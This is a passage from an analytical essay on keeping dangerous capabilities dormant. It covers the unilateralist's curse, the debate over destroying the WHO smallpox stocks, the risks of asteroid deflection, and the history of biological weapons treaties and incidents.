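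Dormancy is especially fragile for knowledge, because the people who hold it may not know of one another. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and Bostrom and his co-authors think it plausible that others who had noticed the same thing also kept quiet. After war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which according to Bostrom and his co-authors started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

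Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the right threshold rises from about half a standard deviation with two holders to a full standard deviation with four. They could also vote, and requiring a majority among five holders would cut the chance of a mistaken act from 58% to about 3%. Requiring all five to agree would nearly eliminate that chance, but it would let one pessimist block a good use. If the true value were one standard deviation above zero, at least one of the five would refuse 58% of the time. An international nuclear force would face the same trade-off.

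Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the principle. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of those with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes this admission. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every agent, because an agent who allows for being wrong will act more cautiously.

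The second reply is right about ideal agents, though Bostrom and colleagues had already doubted that real people could do the calculation. The first reply is stronger. A leak is irreversible too, so permanence alone can't make lone action wrong. But the damage Ellsberg could have done was limited, and his information would have lost much of its value if he had waited until the war ended. A gene drive worth releasing this year will usually still be worth releasing in five years, and a mistaken release could spread across a continent.

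### What a threat to reply can do

Schell thought that a disarmed world would be safe because if one country rearmed, others would too, cancelling its advantage. This works only if the response takes something away from the first mover. Bostrom and colleagues' example of rabbits in Australia shows how restrictive that condition is. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released one or two dozen European rabbits, partly to hunt them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Other landowners could have released rabbits too, but this gave Austin no reason to hold back, because their response would only have added more rabbits.

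A threat to reply in kind also won't deter someone who means well. A government that believes its gene drive will benefit everyone would be pleased to see its neighbours release the same one. Other penalties, such as sanctions or war, can still deter such a government, but they don't require anyone to keep the dangerous capability.

Before carrying the nuclear idea over to another capability, it helps to ask four things.

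1. Can a response arrive in time? A state with surviving plants might rebuild nuclear weapons within weeks or months, which is too late to stop a quick seizure of territory but not too late to end a monopoly.
2. Does the response undo the harm, or only punish it? A rebuilt arsenal removes the violator's advantage. It does not restore a destroyed city.
3. Can outsiders see that the capability is dormant? They can weigh plutonium and watch an enrichment plant, though they may miss what a state hid earlier.
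4. Does developing or storing the capability add danger of its own? Dormant nuclear plants could have accidents, and their drills could start a crisis.

### The smallpox stocks

A collection of frozen smallpox virus is the closest thing to a working example of dormancy outside the nuclear field. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) gives an estimate of 300 million smallpox deaths in the twentieth century alone. Vaccination eliminated the disease. The last outbreak, in Birmingham in 1978, began in a medical school that had a smallpox laboratory. The first victim died, and governments saw that the remaining danger lay in laboratories.

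During the mid-1980s, according to WHO, the World Health Organization, the known stocks went to two centres, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. They are now at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk, and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Everyone expected this to be a short stage before destruction. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, has been postponing the end ever since:

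- In 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the dangers of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits of research, as Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, reported. Other scientists objected.
- In 1996 the Assembly decided on destruction in June 1999, by WHO's account.
- In 2002, with that date past and the research unfinished, the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary" retention.
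- In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but named no date, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).
- In 2024 it endorsed continued retention, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, as WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records. Variola is the smallpox virus.

This outcome should worry anyone who, like Müller, would accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage. The virus could be kept indefinitely without anyone deciding to do so, as long as each meeting found that the research was not quite finished. Campaigners for destruction suspected that it never would be. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement complained that the number of approved projects was growing when a major review had implied that it should be falling towards zero.

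Supporters of keeping the live virus can point to tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which American regulators approved in July 2018. That year most of WHO's advisers saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines beyond those already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, but most still wanted it for developing a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. A 2010 review commissioned by WHO had gone further, concluding, in Asher's summary, that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

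The second drug has since become a better argument for keeping the virus. In 2025 WHO reported rare cases in which mpox, a disease related to smallpox, had become resistant to tecovirimat during long treatment. Mpox had caused about 125,000 confirmed cases between 2022 and 2024, and member states agreed that the smallpox research had helped the response. Supporters can call this option value, since nobody in 1996 was keeping the smallpox virus to fight mpox. Critics can answer that people will find a new purpose for any research programme that continues for another thirty years. Both may be true, and the advisers themselves wanted work on diagnostic tests to use as little live virus as possible.

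The smallpox stocks do very little as a deterrent. If one holder released the virus, the other would gain nothing by releasing more, and the disease would soon reach its own people. The useful response is vaccination, which doesn't require smallpox virus because manufacturers grow a different, milder one. In 2019 WHO put the world's vaccine stockpiles at 600 to 700 million doses, less than a tenth of what it would take to vaccinate everyone. That might be enough for its advisers' plan, which was to vaccinate only patients' contacts and the people treating them. Vaccines could stop an outbreak, but they could not help the first people to fall ill with a disease that once killed up to 30% of its victims.

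Outsiders can observe this dormancy better than most, but not as well as the rules suggest. WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years, but its list, *Biosafety inspection reports*, shows no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none to CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably explains much of the gap. The US withdrawal from WHO, announced on 22 January 2026 in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), put new strain on the arrangement. Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned in a letter that leaving would raise biosecurity risks, because WHO sets the standards for both repositories and governs their inspection. CDC still let the inspectors in three months later, and WHO (2026) found sustained compliance and nothing that needed immediate correction.

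Inspectors can check only the stores they know about. In June 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 old vials labelled variola or suspected of containing it. Six held live smallpox virus, including one strain that scientists had not seen before. The vials were studied and then destroyed in front of WHO witnesses. They had been outside the agreed system for decades, in one of the two countries that ran it.

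No known escape has occurred at either repository in about forty years, which is reassuring, but that is too short a period to show whether the risk is tolerable. If the two laboratories together had a 1% chance of an escape each year, there would still be about a 67% chance of forty years without one. A 1% yearly risk is four times the limit in the gene drive example for a wait of a century.

Destruction has become less final. In 2015 an advisory group told WHO that synthetic biology had increased the risk that smallpox could return. WHO forbids attempts to recreate the virus and limits how much of its DNA any other laboratory may hold, but neither rule would stop a determined violator. Destroying the vials would therefore remove less danger than it would have in 1996. It would also give up less, because governments could in principle recreate the virus if they ever badly needed it. The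 first change weakens the case for destruction and the second strengthens it, but people on each side of the dispute tend to cite only one.

The remaining, fairly narrow disagreement is over whether developing a second or third drug requires live virus. If it does, there is a case for keeping the stocks until the drug exists. Otherwise, the stocks pose a small risk every year for very little benefit, and setting a date to destroy them is overdue.

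### Asteroid deflection

A capability built for protection can also be dangerous. In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that a system able to push a threatening asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They wanted astronomers to find and track asteroids, but thought that, given human frailty, building a deflection system too early might create a much greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

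Geometry supports part of this argument. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so for each asteroid that hits Earth, more than two thousand of the same size pass closer than the Moon. Anyone who controlled a deflection system would have many near misses that they could try to redirect toward Earth.

The natural risk is small. An asteroid a kilometre wide, large enough to cause worldwide damage, hits Earth roughly once in half a million years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is due to hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk is something like 1 in 100,000 per century. If a permanently ready system had even a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of being used to steer a large asteroid into Earth, it would add ten times as much danger as it could remove. Smaller asteroids hit much more often and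 could destroy a city, so they strengthen the case for a defence, but only against small objects.

A good objection is that an asteroid makes a bad weapon. The attacker would wait years for it to arrive and could not easily choose the target, and a state capable of this would have nuclear weapons or could build them faster. Astronomers in many countries would also see the orbit change. The delay and visibility make the capability unusually suitable for dormancy, because others would have time to respond and could push the asteroid away again.

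Other countries would still be at a disadvantage because they would start later than the attacker and so need a more powerful system. If ten years remain before impact, changing an asteroid's speed by about one centimetre per second is enough to turn a hit into a miss, but with one year left the change must be about ten times larger. Mutual protection would therefore require other countries to be at least as capable as the attacker in practice, not just in theory.

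Asteroid deflection also has a deadline, unlike the gene drive. In early 2025 astronomers briefly estimated a 3% chance that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit Earth in December 2032, before further observations ruled it out. If the threat had been real, governments would have had about eight years to respond. NASA took about five years to get its deflection test, DART, from preliminary design to a collision with a small asteroid in September 2022. The collision shortened that asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A comet from the outer solar system might give only a year or two of warning.

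Sagan and Ostro's advice looks sound for most asteroids, because good tracking lets governments keep the knowledge and build a deflection system only once they have found an object to deflect. The advice fails for comets, and protection against them means accepting some of the danger of a system kept ready. DART has already narrowed the choice since 1994, though it was a single test on a small target, much less than would be needed to steer an asteroid into Earth.

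### Biological weapons

Governments once relied on the threat of retaliation to deter the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind if another state broke the ban. In effect, the protocol banned only first use, and states could still develop and stockpile the weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further and banned development, production and stockpiling. It could not ban the underlying industry, because the skills and equipment that could serve a weapons programme also make vaccines and medicines. The convention therefore allows states to work with dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. Any country with a modern pharmaceutical industry has a latent weapons capability as a by-product, which Ford calls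 Tier Two.

Outsiders can see very little of this latency. A nuclear programme needs fissile material, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh. Biology has no close equivalent, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Even inspections might not be enough. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty would give them, and the government still told them that its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. Nobody could confidently write a Schelling-style schedule for such a country.

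The Soviet Union came close to having a biological virtual arsenal. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, including a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, designed to begin mass production when war approached. The plant did not make anyone safer by deterring a rival's programme, because the United States had ended its own in 1969 and a secret plant cannot deter anyone.

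Keeping such a capability has also killed people when no government decided to use it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, which would mean that the attacker came from a programme that existed only for defence. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later judged, however, that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

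A treaty that allowed each state a regulated team and plant for making biological weapons would be worse than the present ban. The teams would add risks of accidents and misuse by insiders, and inspectors could hardly tell a permitted programme from a forbidden one. Retaliating with a contagious disease would also endanger the country that released it. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so a threat to retaliate with it is at least conceivable. But a government needs to know who attacked it before it can retaliate, and the FBI took years to investigate the 2001 anthrax attacks.

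When defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme around the end of the Cold War, the United States and Britain did not rebuild their own. They pressed Moscow in private and then negotiated, which we would not expect if Schell's second premise were true. They could respond this way because they had nuclear weapons, which President Nixon had also relied on when he gave up the American biological programme in 1969. Biological disarmament shows that a ban can survive a huge violation without a reply in kind, but this ban has always been backed by other weapons that were ready to use.
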